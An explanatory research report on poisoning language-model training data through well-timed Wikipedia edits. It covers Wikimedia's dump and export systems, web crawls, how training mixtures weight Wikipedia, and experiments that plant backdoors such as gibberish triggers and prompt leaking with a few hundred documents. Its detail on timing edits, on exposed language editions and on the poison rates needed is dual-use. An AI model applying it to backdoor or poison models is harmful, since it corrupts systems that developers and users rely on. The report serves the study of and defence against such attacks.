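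Some errors last for years when nobody has a reason to look at them. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes an analysis of 1,181 citations to retracted papers. For citations that editors had added before the retraction, the median time to correction was 3.68 years. These citations differ from a planted sentence because they were fine when added and the articles didn't change when the papers were retracted, so patrollers who check recent edits would have had nothing to notice. Still, they show how slow correction becomes when it depends on a reader who happens to know about the error.

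The delays in the 2023 study are probably too short for a single, carefully disguised edit. They may be about right, or even too long, for a burst of similar edits from one account, because an editor who finds one can find the others from there.

### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for other editions of Wikipedia, using the languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. The researchers could analyse 35 of its 39 non-English languages. They couldn't get the German, Chinese and Czech dumps for the period they studied, and the Tagalog edition had too little data.

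The share of articles within reach ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across the 35 editions, with a median of 8.2%, and was higher than for English in 22 of them. The typical edition was only a little easier to poison than English Wikipedia, but in the most exposed one, a single well-timed edit had about a one in four chance of ending up in the snapshot.

Smaller editions were easier targets, which Carlini and colleagues attribute mainly to more predictable copying times rather than to fewer patrollers. A small edition takes less time to dump, so predictions of when an article will be copied have less room for error. It also changes less between dumps, so the software works through it at a steadier speed. Larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had reachable shares similar to the English edition's.

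Slow reverts may still add to the risk. The researchers had to identify the usual words for reverts in every language, although none of them was an active contributor to any edition. They expected to have found only some of the reverts, many of them automated. Since bots tend to work faster than people, the measured delays are probably too short, which would make the estimated shares of reachable articles too low. The slow reverts on the Hindi and Marathi Wikipedias also suggest a higher risk.

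The lowest figures are the least reliable. In a quiet edition, neighbouring articles may be edited too rarely to narrow the brackets. Suppose the dump copies an article at 12:00, but the surrounding edits show only that this happened between 06:00 and 18:00. The formula then counts the attacker's edit only if it comes before 06:00 and lasts until 18:00, which is at least twelve hours. But an edit made at 11:45 would have needed to last only 15 minutes to be copied.

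Carlini and colleagues attribute the very small values for the Slovak and Slovenian editions to a lack of edits. These values do not show that the two editions were safe, because the lack of edits makes it harder for researchers to confirm when the dump copied an article but does not help editors catch a bad edit. It would also make the attacker's predictions less certain, so the true figures could be anywhere from the published values to much higher ones.

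Patrolling also seems to vary a great deal between languages. Some editions use a system called FlaggedRevs, in which an experienced editor has to review certain edits before ordinary readers see them. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) compares the waiting times that 11 language editions reported for edits still under review, which ranged from minutes to months. Readers may never see a bad edit that is awaiting review, but it would presumably still enter a snapshot. A dump takes the latest revision of each page, and the dump commands described earlier don't check whether anyone has reviewed it.

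The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* found that 68% of revisions on Swedish Wikipedia in October 2024 had gone unreviewed. Most of these looked harmless, with low scores from a model that estimates how likely an edit is to need reverting. A noticeable share of the unreviewed revisions on the German and Polish editions had elevated scores. German was also one of the editions that Carlini and colleagues could not analyse, so there is no published estimate of the share of articles within an attacker's reach on one of the largest Wikipedias.

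## Snapshots and web crawls as they are made now

Wikimedia has partly replaced the dump system that Carlini and colleagues studied. On 12 January 2026, staff decided to publish files from a second system alongside the old ones, run both systems only once a month, and deprecate part of the old output (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). Users can still download deprecated files but should stop relying on them. The new files are called MediaWiki Content File Exports.

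The change to a monthly schedule surprised volunteers. When the mid-month dump for 20 January did not start, one complained that the change had broken people's workflows, and an engineer admitted that Wikimedia should have announced it in advance.

An attacker now gets about half as many chances. The chance that an untimed edit lasting four minutes enters a dump falls from about one in 5,500 to one in 11,000. The schedule alone doesn't change the odds that a well-timed edit gets in. But a bad revision that gets in now stays in the newest dump for a month instead of about two weeks.

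### The file that most developers use

Volunteers recommend the "pages-articles" file to most users. Soon after the January decision, a volunteer who runs several bots noticed that the new exports have no equivalent. An engineer replied that Wikimedia had no plan to remove the file from the old system. Wikimedia was deprecating only "pages-meta-current", which adds the talk and user pages, and "pages-meta-history", which has every revision.

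In answer to a September 2025 report of a faulty download, *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* (OloffTheMeta, 2025), an engineer had already named the same two groups of files as the ones that would move to the new system.

Wikimedia's public downloads page is less clear. By August 2026, it listed the new exports first and described the old system's XML dumps (XML is the format that packages the text) as deprecated, without an exception for pages-articles. Wikimedia also hopes to turn off the old XML export eventually, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. This doesn't show that Wikimedia has stopped producing pages-articles, but a developer who reads only the downloads page would reasonably think the file is being phased out.

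In July 2025 engineers moved the old system from dedicated servers to Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a shared pool of machines. Logs from September 2025 show that the articles still came in pieces, each covering a range of page IDs. The first piece ran from 1 to 41,242, as it did in October 2020. The old system therefore very likely still copies articles in order of ID, at different times for different articles.

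An outsider may no longer be able to predict those times as well as in 2022. Carlini and colleagues measured their prediction error of about an hour on the old servers, and the workers may not keep as steady a pace on the new ones. The previous dump is also now a month old when the next one starts, so gradual changes in speed have more time to build up.

The move also caused a faulty download, which was about three times its normal size because the job that joins the pieces together had run four times. An engineer suspected that the job kept running out of memory and that each new attempt added the pieces to an unfinished file. This fault came after the text was already in the pieces, so it would not have affected copying times, but a similar failure in an earlier step might.

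### Exports from an internal table

The new system collects records of edits instead of having a worker go through the live pages. Wikipedia's software sends out a record whenever somebody saves an edit, and in the design set out in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, these records feed a large internal table. The table has every revision of every page on all of Wikimedia's wikis, and Wikimedia updates it daily.

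A smaller table has only the current revision of each page. Wikimedia updates this one daily too, processing about 25 terabytes of data each time, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The monthly export job writes its files from the two tables.

This changes when the system selects an article's revision, but not how. The smaller table has the newest revision, regardless of quality, and the engineers do not describe any step that applies later reverts to a finished export.

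The table can also fall behind the live site, because some records of changes get lost before they reach it. The first version of the design did not address this problem. Engineers later added checks that compare the table with copies of Wikipedia's database, over both the last 24 hours and the wikis' full history, and repair the differences. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consider renaming columns and/or table to abide by the data modeling guidelines* shows that by January 2025 the log of suspected mismatches had more than 826 million entries. The system was still in development then, and many of these entries were presumably repeats.

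According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike*, if a daily update of the smaller table fails, a later one picks up the missed changes. A day's delay hardly matters for most purposes, but if the missing record is for a revert, the table would still list the bad revision as the newest. An export could then include a sentence that editors had removed from the live page well before the cut-off. The engineers do not report how often a page is out of date when an export starts.

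The exact cut-off for edits is also unclear. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* gives the export job's schedule and the tables it reads, but no rule for the latest edit that can be included. Each export goes into a dated folder, but the date does not establish the cut-off. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), an engineer reran the export for 15 October 2025 to check new code. The engineer did not record whether the second run read the table as it had been on that date or as it was at the time of the rerun.

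The engineers also don't explain whether all articles share one cut-off. In a test, the job took a little over 26 hours to write out the full history of English Wikipedia. The length of the run doesn't affect which revisions are included if the job reads one fixed version of the table throughout, but articles could still have different cut-offs if it reads the table in parts while daily updates arrive. The table software can keep earlier versions of a table, so a single cut-off is technically possible, but this doesn't show that the job uses one.

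### A common cut-off compared with a rolling copy

If a snapshot had a single cut-off at noon, it would include an edit made at 11:59 and leave out one made at 12:01, whichever articles they were in. In a rolling copy, two articles can have cut-offs many hours apart.

With a single cut-off, an attacker would have only one time to find out, so the brackets and fitted lines of the 2023 study would be unnecessary. If that time were public, timing an edit would be easier than in 2022. The reachable share would probably be higher than 6.5%, because timing errors were a major reason that figure wasn't higher.

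If the snapshot time were not public, an attacker would have to edit early to be safe, and the edit would have to last longer. That would help, but about 10% of reverts in Carlini and colleagues' data took more than a day, so some edits would survive even a full day of uncertainty.

A single cut-off would make large attacks harder, though. With a rolling copy, one person can spread edits over most of a day, as the workers reach one article after another. With a single cut-off, all the bad edits have to be live at the same moment, so the attacker must either make them in a burst, which is likely to run into rate limits, or start early and hope the first ones last. An editor who finds one bad edit can also remove the rest before the cut-off, whereas in a rolling copy some would already be in the snapshot. The change would therefore matter most for an attacker with a handful of targets.

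A known cut-off would also help anyone checking a snapshot afterwards, because they could list the edits from the hours before it and see which ones editors soon reverted. With a rolling copy, they first have to estimate when the software reached each article. Snapshots could also be randomised or delayed, but the records of the new system do not mention either.

The 6.5% figure is for the 2022 dump, and we can't calculate one for the new exports from these arguments alone. A new estimate would need the actual cut-off rule and newer data on reverts.

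### Datasets that keep an old snapshot

Many developers never download a dump. They use a dataset that someone else made from one, so the text may have been copied years before the model is trained. Wiki-40B dates from 2020, and anyone who trains on it today gets articles from that year or earlier. The standard Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, was for a long time based on a dump from November 2023. A developer who loaded it in the summer of 2025 missed more than a year and a half of corrections.

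An attacker cannot add new edits to a dataset that already exists, but a bad revision captured when the dataset was made will stay in it for as long as people use the dataset.

Some datasets are more up to date. *Wikipedia Monthly*, also on Hugging Face, offers cleaned text from a new dump each month. Its January 2026 export had 56.3 million articles in 342 languages. Users can choose the latest version or a dated one, going back to September 2025. A malicious edit captured in one dump normally disappears from the latest version after a month, because the next dump has the corrected article, but it stays in the dated version made from that dump. Researchers have good reason to choose a dated version, so that others can repeat their work on exactly the same text.

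Errors in a snapshot can also spread to datasets that do not look like Wikipedia. In an appendix to the first version of their study, Carlini and colleagues give the example of DBpedia, a database of facts that software extracts from Wikipedia snapshots. People can ask it, for example, which politicians were gang members. One false detail in an article when the snapshot is taken could put a real person on that list. Carlini and colleagues expect such an error could last for months, since DBpedia may update its public service even less often than Wikimedia makes dumps.

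The effect on question-answering datasets depends on how they store the answers. Some pair each question with a database query, so a false entry in the database changes the answer. Others store the answer itself, which a later bad edit cannot alter. Carlini and colleagues point out that storing the answer gives limited protection. A model can learn the falsehood from a poisoned snapshot in pretraining and retain it after further training on clean questions.

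### Wikimedia Enterprise

Wikimedia Enterprise is the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service for organisations that use a lot of its content, and its customers include large AI companies. They can download whole editions, request single articles or receive a feed of every change as it happens. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*, the service opened to the public in June 2021, and since July 2025 it has also supplied the changes in files that each cover one hour.

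Until March 2025, Wikimedia put copies of Enterprise's snapshots for some wikis on its public download site twice a month, and no account was needed to download them. The Enterprise team announced the end of these copies in Wikimedia Phabricator's *NEW/CHANGE FEATURE REQUEST* (2025), where one user objected that getting the files now took a separate account and several requests instead of a single download. A free account still allows a fresh snapshot every month.

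Because customers can choose when to request a snapshot, an outsider can't tell from Wikimedia's public calendar when a particular company takes its copy. The changelog gives no rule for which revision of each article a snapshot includes, so it's unclear whether these snapshots have a common cut-off.

The live feed delivers a bad edit almost at once and the revert a few minutes later. A company that always replaces the old revision with the new one will have the bad text for only those few minutes, and the text will enter a training corpus only if the company happens to freeze its copy during that time. But a company that stored every revision and trained on all of them would include the bad edit no matter when the attacker made it. AI companies have published little about how they use these feeds in training.

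Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* notes that corpus builders usually flatten a dump into plain text and lose the details of who made the last revision and when. They then can't easily tell which revision of an article they trained on. Enterprise's free dataset, which has about 10.5 million English and French articles, identifies the exact revision of each and includes a model's estimate of how likely editors are to revert it. The dataset is a snapshot taken in May 2026.

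Wikimedia Enterprise may be reducing direct scraping. It reports that its partners are moving away from their own crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages one after another and save them. These partners include Pleias, a company that trains language models on open data. The report comes from the seller, but it suggests that some of these organisations had been collecting articles from the live site.

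### Web crawls

Most of the text in large training corpora comes from crawls of the open web. The best-known source is Common Crawl, an organisation that copies billions of pages roughly once a month and publishes them for free. The 2024 version of Carlini and colleagues' study refers to an appendix on Common Crawl but does not include it. The first version, from 2023, includes the appendix, but most of it concerns expired domains, and it does not test whether anyone could predict when the crawler visits a page.

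Common Crawl publishes the dates of each crawl. One ran from 24 September to 8 October 2022 and collected 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains. These dates narrow the time of a visit to a page to only about two weeks. A four-minute edit made at a random time in that period would have had roughly one chance in 5,000 of being live during a single visit, about the same chance as an untimed edit had of being captured by one of the twice-monthly Wikipedia dumps of 2022. The crawler may also skip the page, since a crawl does not cover everything that earlier ones did.

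The appendix has some evidence that Common Crawl visits sites unevenly. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains that had appeared in earlier crawls and checked how often Common Crawl had recorded a response from each. One domain accounted for more than 90% of the responses. The researchers had set the domains to return an error so that nobody would collect the content, and the errors may have affected how often the crawler came back. Even so, the pattern is very different from that of a dump, which moves steadily through a list of page IDs.

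As in split-view poisoning, a website's owner doesn't need to predict when a crawler will visit. The attack on Common Crawl that Carlini and colleagues describe therefore relies on buying expired domains. Pages the attacker alters can enter every new crawl for as long as the attacker keeps the domain.

Common Crawl's size protects it to some extent, but developers seldom train on all of it. They select and clean a small part, and any planted text that survives makes up a much larger share of that part. Carlini and colleagues calculate that one megabyte of planted text would be about 2.5 billionths of a whole crawl. In CC-100, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, the same megabyte would be about 12 millionths of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. These are poison rates by amount of text, not by number of documents, and they assume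 that the whole megabyte passes the filters.

Wikipedia articles also reach training corpora through web crawls. Common Crawl includes many Wikipedia pages, and so does C4, a widely used corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl. Carlini and colleagues, however, write that Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, and they treat the dumps as the source of Wikipedia text. Some developers remove the crawled pages because they already have a cleaner copy from a dump, while others leave them in. A corpus can therefore have two versions of the same article, copied weeks or years apart, and an edit that lasts only minutes is unlikely to be in both.

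The crawled version can also differ from the dump in Wikipedia editions that hold some edits for review. A crawler normally visits as an ordinary reader, so it should get the last approved revision, whereas a dump includes the latest revision, approved or not.

Other websites republish Wikipedia articles, and crawlers collect those copies too. If a site copies an article during the two minutes when it mentions the green door, the sentence may stay on that site long after the revert, and a crawler can collect it at any time.

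## How heavily training mixtures weight Wikipedia

The effect a captured revision can have on a model depends partly on how much of the training text comes from Wikipedia. Developers combine several sources into a training mixture and choose each source's share, which they usually measure in tokens (words and pieces of words).

A source's share of the training mixture can differ from its share of the raw text. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of encyclopedia articles and 990 billion tokens of web pages, so the encyclopedia is 1% of the raw text. If the developer trains on the articles three times and on the web pages once, the encyclopedia supplies 30 billion of the 1,020 billion training tokens, or about 2.9%. This is upweighting, which means giving a source a larger share of the mixture than its share of the raw text, usually by repeating it.

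Each run through a source is a pass (developers say "epoch"). The number of passes is

passes = share of the mixture × tokens in the whole training run ÷ tokens in one copy of the source.

The result can be below one. At 0.5 passes, the model sees only about half of the source.

### Mixtures from 2018 to 2023

OpenAI upweighted Wikipedia when it trained GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that English Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the roughly 499 billion tokens of raw text, or 0.6%, but 3% of the 300 billion tokens used in training. Training made 3.4 passes over the articles (the rounded figures would give 3.0). Filtered web pages from Common Crawl were 82% of the raw text but only 60% of the mixture, and training made 0.44 passes over them. A false sentence in OpenAI's copy of Wikipedia would therefore have come up three or four times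 in training, while one on a random web page from Common Crawl would more likely than not have been left out.

Four other mixtures from these years have similar documentation. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google model for analysing text, and *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) presents an open English corpus. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) covers DeepMind's Chinchilla, and *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) covers Meta's first LLaMA model. The raw shares in the table follow from the sizes the developers give for each source.

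| Mixture | One copy of Wikipedia | Share of raw text | Share of mixture | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 2.5 billion words | 76% | 76% | about 40 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 billion tokens | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile (2021) | 6.9 GB | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | about 4 billion tokens | 0.2% | 1% | 3.4 |
| LLaMA (2023) | 83 GB, in 20 languages | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.45 |

The rows don't all use the same unit. BERT's shares are measured in words and The Pile's in bytes. The mixture shares for GPT-3, Chinchilla and LLaMA are measured in tokens, but LLaMA's raw share is measured in disk space. For Chinchilla, the published disk size of 0.001 terabytes is far too small for six million articles, so the table uses a figure calculated from the number of passes.

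BERT's developers trained it on each Wikipedia article about 40 times, but they did not give Wikipedia extra weight. They repeated the whole corpus equally, and Wikipedia made up most of it because the only other source was 800 million words of books.

The 6.5% estimate of the reachable share comes from 2022, so it does not describe the snapshot used to train the original BERT. According to *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023), that model's exact dump is unknown. The estimate could apply to later copies of BERT, because BERT's developers advised anyone reproducing their work to download the latest dump. The 2023 replication used the one from 1 August 2022.

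The estimate fits LLaMA much better because Touvron and colleagues took their Wikipedia text from dumps made between June and August 2022, and Carlini and colleagues plotted the dump from 1 June 2022.

### Why developers repeat Wikipedia

Developers repeat Wikipedia because they consider it better than most web text and there is not much of it. Brown and colleagues found that lightly filtered web pages were lower quality than curated sources, so they sampled more often from the sources they rated highly. In exchange, they accepted "a small amount of overfitting", meaning the model might memorise some passages instead of learning general patterns from them. Gao and colleagues valued Wikipedia for its clean, explanatory prose and its range of subjects.

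The evidence that repetition helps is weaker than its common use suggests. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, describes upweighting knowledge-rich sources as common practice. It also reports a test of small models trained on different mixtures, one of which doubled the amount of Wikipedia, academic papers and books. Increasing this kind of material made a model better at predicting academic papers, but all the mixtures did about equally well on web text. The extra papers may explain most of the gain, so the test doesn't show much about Wikipedia.

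Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, cite research showing that the returns from repeating a document fall quickly once a model has seen it more than a handful of times. They avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

This limit matters because training runs have grown while Wikipedia has stayed about the same size. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining mixture has 5.93 trillion. To keep Wikipedia at its 3% share in GPT-3, the Olmo team would have had to repeat it about 48 times. Even seven passes would have brought it to only 0.4%.

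### Recent open mixtures

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so Wikipedia's share can be measured. *OLMo* (2024) lists 6.2 million Wikipedia documents with 3.7 billion tokens in the Dolma corpus, or roughly 0.1% of it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports nearly the same share for the next version, in which Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 3.7 billion of about 3.9 trillion tokens. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the models were trained for between 1 and 1.5 passes over that mixture, depending on their size.

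The Olmo 3 team built a pool of cleaned text, called Dolma 3, and drew the training mixture from it. Dolma 3's encyclopedia text comes from the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, as they stood in March 2023.

| Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Dolma 3 | Pool | Training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3.69 billion of 9.31 trillion (0.040%) | 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion (0.042%) |
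| Documents | 6.67 million of 9.97 billion (0.067%) | 4.24 million of 3.87 billion (0.11%) |

Training therefore made only about 0.7 passes over Wikipedia. It skipped more than a third of the articles in the pool, so a bad revision in the March 2023 snapshot could have been left out by chance at this stage. Wikipedia's share of documents still rose because the team discarded about two-thirds of the web pages.

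Ettinger and colleagues did repeat other sources. They trained the model on about 4.5 passes over a collection of mathematical web pages, 3 over program code, and up to 7 over the best general web pages. They chose these weights largely by training many very small models on different mixtures, testing each one, and calculating from the results which mixture should work best. They also argue that a small source, however valuable, may have little effect in pretraining and is better kept for a later stage, which may be why they didn't repeat Wikipedia.

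Repeating valued text is still normal elsewhere. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes upweighting within web data that was sorted into quality tiers. The developers repeated the best tiers for several passes and left out the large medium-quality ones.

Commercial developers have become less open about their training mixtures. OpenAI published a full mixture table for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta published one for LLaMA in February 2023. In July 2023, *Llama 2* (2023) summarized its training data as "2 trillion tokens of data from publicly available sources". *OLMo* notes that developers often withhold pretraining data even for open models, let alone closed ones. Without mixture tables, outsiders can't work out Wikipedia's share of the training data for most commercial models or tell whether developers still repeat Wikipedia during training.

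### Languages other than English

Wikipedia's share of training data is often much larger in languages other than English. Carlini and colleagues cite multilingual BERT, which Google trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

Wikipedia is attractive as training data because it offers text in many languages in one format and under one licence. Even so, other text can be plentiful. *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (2020) describes a model trained on Finnish and English. After filtering and removing duplicates, the researchers had about 30 times as much Finnish text as multilingual BERT got from the Finnish Wikipedia. One copy of that Wikipedia text, added to their collection, would make up only about 3% of the Finnish text.

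Wikipedia can also be a small share of the whole mixture but a large share of the text in one language. Touvron and colleagues kept only English pages from Common Crawl when they trained LLaMA, but they included Wikipedia in 20 languages. These editions made up 4.5% of the mixture, yet Wikipedia probably supplied most of the Bulgarian text. For an attacker who wants to influence answers in Bulgarian, Wikipedia's share of the Bulgarian text presumably matters more than its share of the whole mixture.

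### The highest poison rate the attack could produce

Multiplying Wikipedia's share by the reachable share gives a ceiling on the poison rate, which is the fraction of training documents or tokens that are poisoned:

maximum poison rate ≈ reachable share × Wikipedia's share of the mixture.

For BERT, this is 6.5% of 75.8%, or about 4.9% of words. The formula has no separate term for the number of passes because a source's share of the mixture already reflects it.

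| Mixture | Unit | Wikipedia's share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | words | 76% | 4.9% |
| LLaMA | tokens | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 | tokens | 3% | 0.2% |
| The Pile | bytes | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| The Pile | documents | 8% | 0.5% |
| Dolma 3, pool | documents | 0.067% | 0.004% |
| Dolma 3, mixture | documents | 0.11% | 0.007% |
| Dolma 3, mixture | tokens | 0.042% | 0.003% |

The two rows for The Pile show how much the unit matters. Wikipedia articles in that corpus average 1.1 kilobytes, compared with 5.9 for all documents, so Wikipedia makes up a much larger share of the documents than of the bytes. A ceiling in documents for one corpus is therefore not comparable with a ceiling in tokens for another.

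These figures are ceilings because they assume that someone tries to poison every article during a single dump, which rate limits and blocks would prevent. For the Dolma 3 pool, the ceiling of 0.004% would mean about 430,000 poisoned documents. An attacker who made 100 well-timed edits could expect six or seven to succeed, which would be less than one document in a billion.

The ceilings in words, bytes and tokens are even further above any likely attack, because they count all the text of an altered article as poison. An article in the Dolma 3 pool averages about 550 tokens. If the attacker added one 30-token sentence to each article, the poisoned tokens would be about one-eighteenth of the ceiling.

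However, 6.5% is a cautious estimate, and a higher reachable share would raise every ceiling. The ceiling could also be very different for a model trained on other languages. Multilingual BERT was trained only on Wikipedia, so its ceiling for each language would equal the reachable share of the Wikipedia edition in that language, which is 8.2% at the median.

### Whether Wikipedia is too small to matter

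Graf and colleagues object that earlier research on poisoning pretraining data concentrated on established sources such as Wikipedia, which do not represent the size or variety of a modern corpus. Their main evidence is that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. On this view, Wikipedia's vulnerability to attack is weak evidence that anyone could poison pretraining data at web scale.

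They propose reader comments as a way to poison web pages outside Wikipedia. In their sample of Common Crawl pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction and filtering reduce that to 0.13% of crawled pages, which they compare with 0.067% for all of Wikipedia.

If anything, the comparison favors Wikipedia. The 0.13% is also a ceiling, since it assumes a planted comment on every page that takes comments, so it should be compared with Wikipedia's ceiling of 0.004%. Graf and colleagues' figure is a share of crawled pages before cleaning, whereas Wikipedia's is a share of the documents left afterwards. Cleaning removes most ordinary pages too, so the surviving comments would make up more than 0.13% of what remains.

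The objection is right if the goal is to poison as much of a corpus as possible, but there are three possible replies.

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) states that developers weight Wikipedia more heavily than web text in nearly every major corpus, and cites Dolma as an example. That was true of GPT-3, The Pile and LLaMA, but it is hardly true of Dolma 3. The Olmo 3 team sampled Wikipedia at 0.7 passes and Common Crawl at about 0.55 on average, while repeating the best web pages several times.

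After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through midtraining, a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. About 3% of this, or 3 billion tokens, came from questions and answers that another language model had written from Wikipedia passages. That is slightly more text than Wikipedia contributed to pretraining, and about 70 times Wikipedia's share of the pretraining mixture. Across both stages, Wikipedia and text derived from it make up only about 0.09% of the tokens. But Ettinger and colleagues report that questions, answers and similar material tend to have an outsized effect on test results, so this percentage may understate the influence of the Wikipedia-derived questions and answers.

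A false statement would also have to survive the rewriting. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived rewriting by a language model, while less natural strings lost their effect. A plausible false sentence in an article could therefore become a question with a false answer, if the model writing the questions picked it.

Several developers have selected web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia or their connection with it. Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia cites and discarded the rest of their Common Crawl pages. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes the English part of CC-100 as web text "filtered to match the style of Wikipedia". Such filters probably let through more copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, but those copies don't count towards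 the official Wikipedia share. This reasoning doesn't apply to Dolma 3, whose classifier was trained on chatbot conversations, instructions and plain-language explanations from Reddit as examples of good text.

Dolma 3 does favour Wikipedia in another way, because its articles skip the web filters. The team stripped the markup and removed documents of 25 words or fewer. A well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance of entering the snapshot, and about 64% of the encyclopedia documents in the pool went into the mixture, so the edit's chance of reaching the model would be about 4%. Comments on pages that Common Crawl collects have about the same chance of surviving extraction and filtering, before counting any that moderators remove. The comment attack can still reach a larger share of the corpus because there are far more pages to try.

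Wikipedia's small share of the training data is a weaker reason to doubt that these attacks would work if an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, regardless of the corpus's size. Training experiments can test whether the number is fixed.

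## Training experiments with small amounts of poisoned text

Even a few hundred malicious edits captured in a snapshot would be a tiny part of a modern training corpus, so the training experiments are relevant mainly because they test whether so little text can change a model. In all the studies described here, the researchers added their own texts directly to the corpus, usually as whole documents, rather than using a poisoned Wikipedia snapshot.

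To reach users of the finished chatbot, the effect also has to outlast post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

### Poisoning a fixed share of the corpus

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so most earlier experiments on large language models added the poison during post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million.

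The team planted four behaviours, each in separate models. Three were backdoors, and the fourth had no trigger.

- **Gibberish.** With the trigger in the prompt, poisoned models answered with nonsense up to 100% of the time, even after post-training. Without it, their answers were as coherent as those of clean models.
- **Repeating the prompt.** This could expose private instructions. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of the prompt than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
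- **Obeying harmful requests.** Post-training removed this effect, and the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still changed their answers, often into incoherent text, so the models may simply have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour.
- **False or slanted comparisons.** The models came to favour one product over another, or the wrong answer to a factual comparison. This bias also survived post-training.

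Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish backdoor, their most effective. It still survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens, or one million tokens, but they report no clear effect at 0.0001%.

The researchers used the Wikipedia estimate to argue that a 0.1% poisoning rate is practical, though they did not derive the rate from it. They multiplied the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could reach, 6.5%, by Wikipedia's share of the OLMo training data, which they give as 4.3%. They concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the data through Wikipedia alone.

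The 4.3% figure for Wikipedia's share of the corpus is probably a mistake. OLMo's documentation lists 3.7 billion Wikipedia tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the corpus. At that share, the ceiling on poisoned text falls to about 0.007%, a fifteenth of the rate in the main experiments. This is still above the 0.001% at which the gibberish backdoor survived, but an attacker would have to edit every article during a single dump to reach the ceiling.

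Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) independently replicated part of this work in *Train Once, Answer All*. To save money, they ran ten unrelated experiments in one training run of 210 billion tokens, about 0.11% of which were poisoned. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model also repeated much more of its prompt when the trigger was present.

### Poisoning a fixed number of documents

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus, larger corpora are safer. In Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, 0.1% would be nearly 6 billion tokens, more than all of English Wikipedia.

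In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models saw more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions to try to plant the gibberish backdoor. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

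The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was a smaller share of the training corpus for larger models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
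| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a success, and all the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended up above 200. The number of poisoned documents needed did not grow with model size, which they think is likely because larger models learn more from each example, and this makes up for the extra clean text in their training data.

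The gibberish backdoor took roughly similar amounts of text in the two studies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one million tokens were enough, while 100,000 had no clear effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 420,000 tokens were enough, but 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, were not. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested theirs before it.

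### Rate, order and density

Souly and colleagues also ran experiments that used less compute to find out what else affects the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. They continued pretraining saved versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. The backdoor in these experiments made the model switch from English to German.

In the experiments, the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% of the training texts. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned texts the model had been trained on so far. The amount of clean text in between made little difference.

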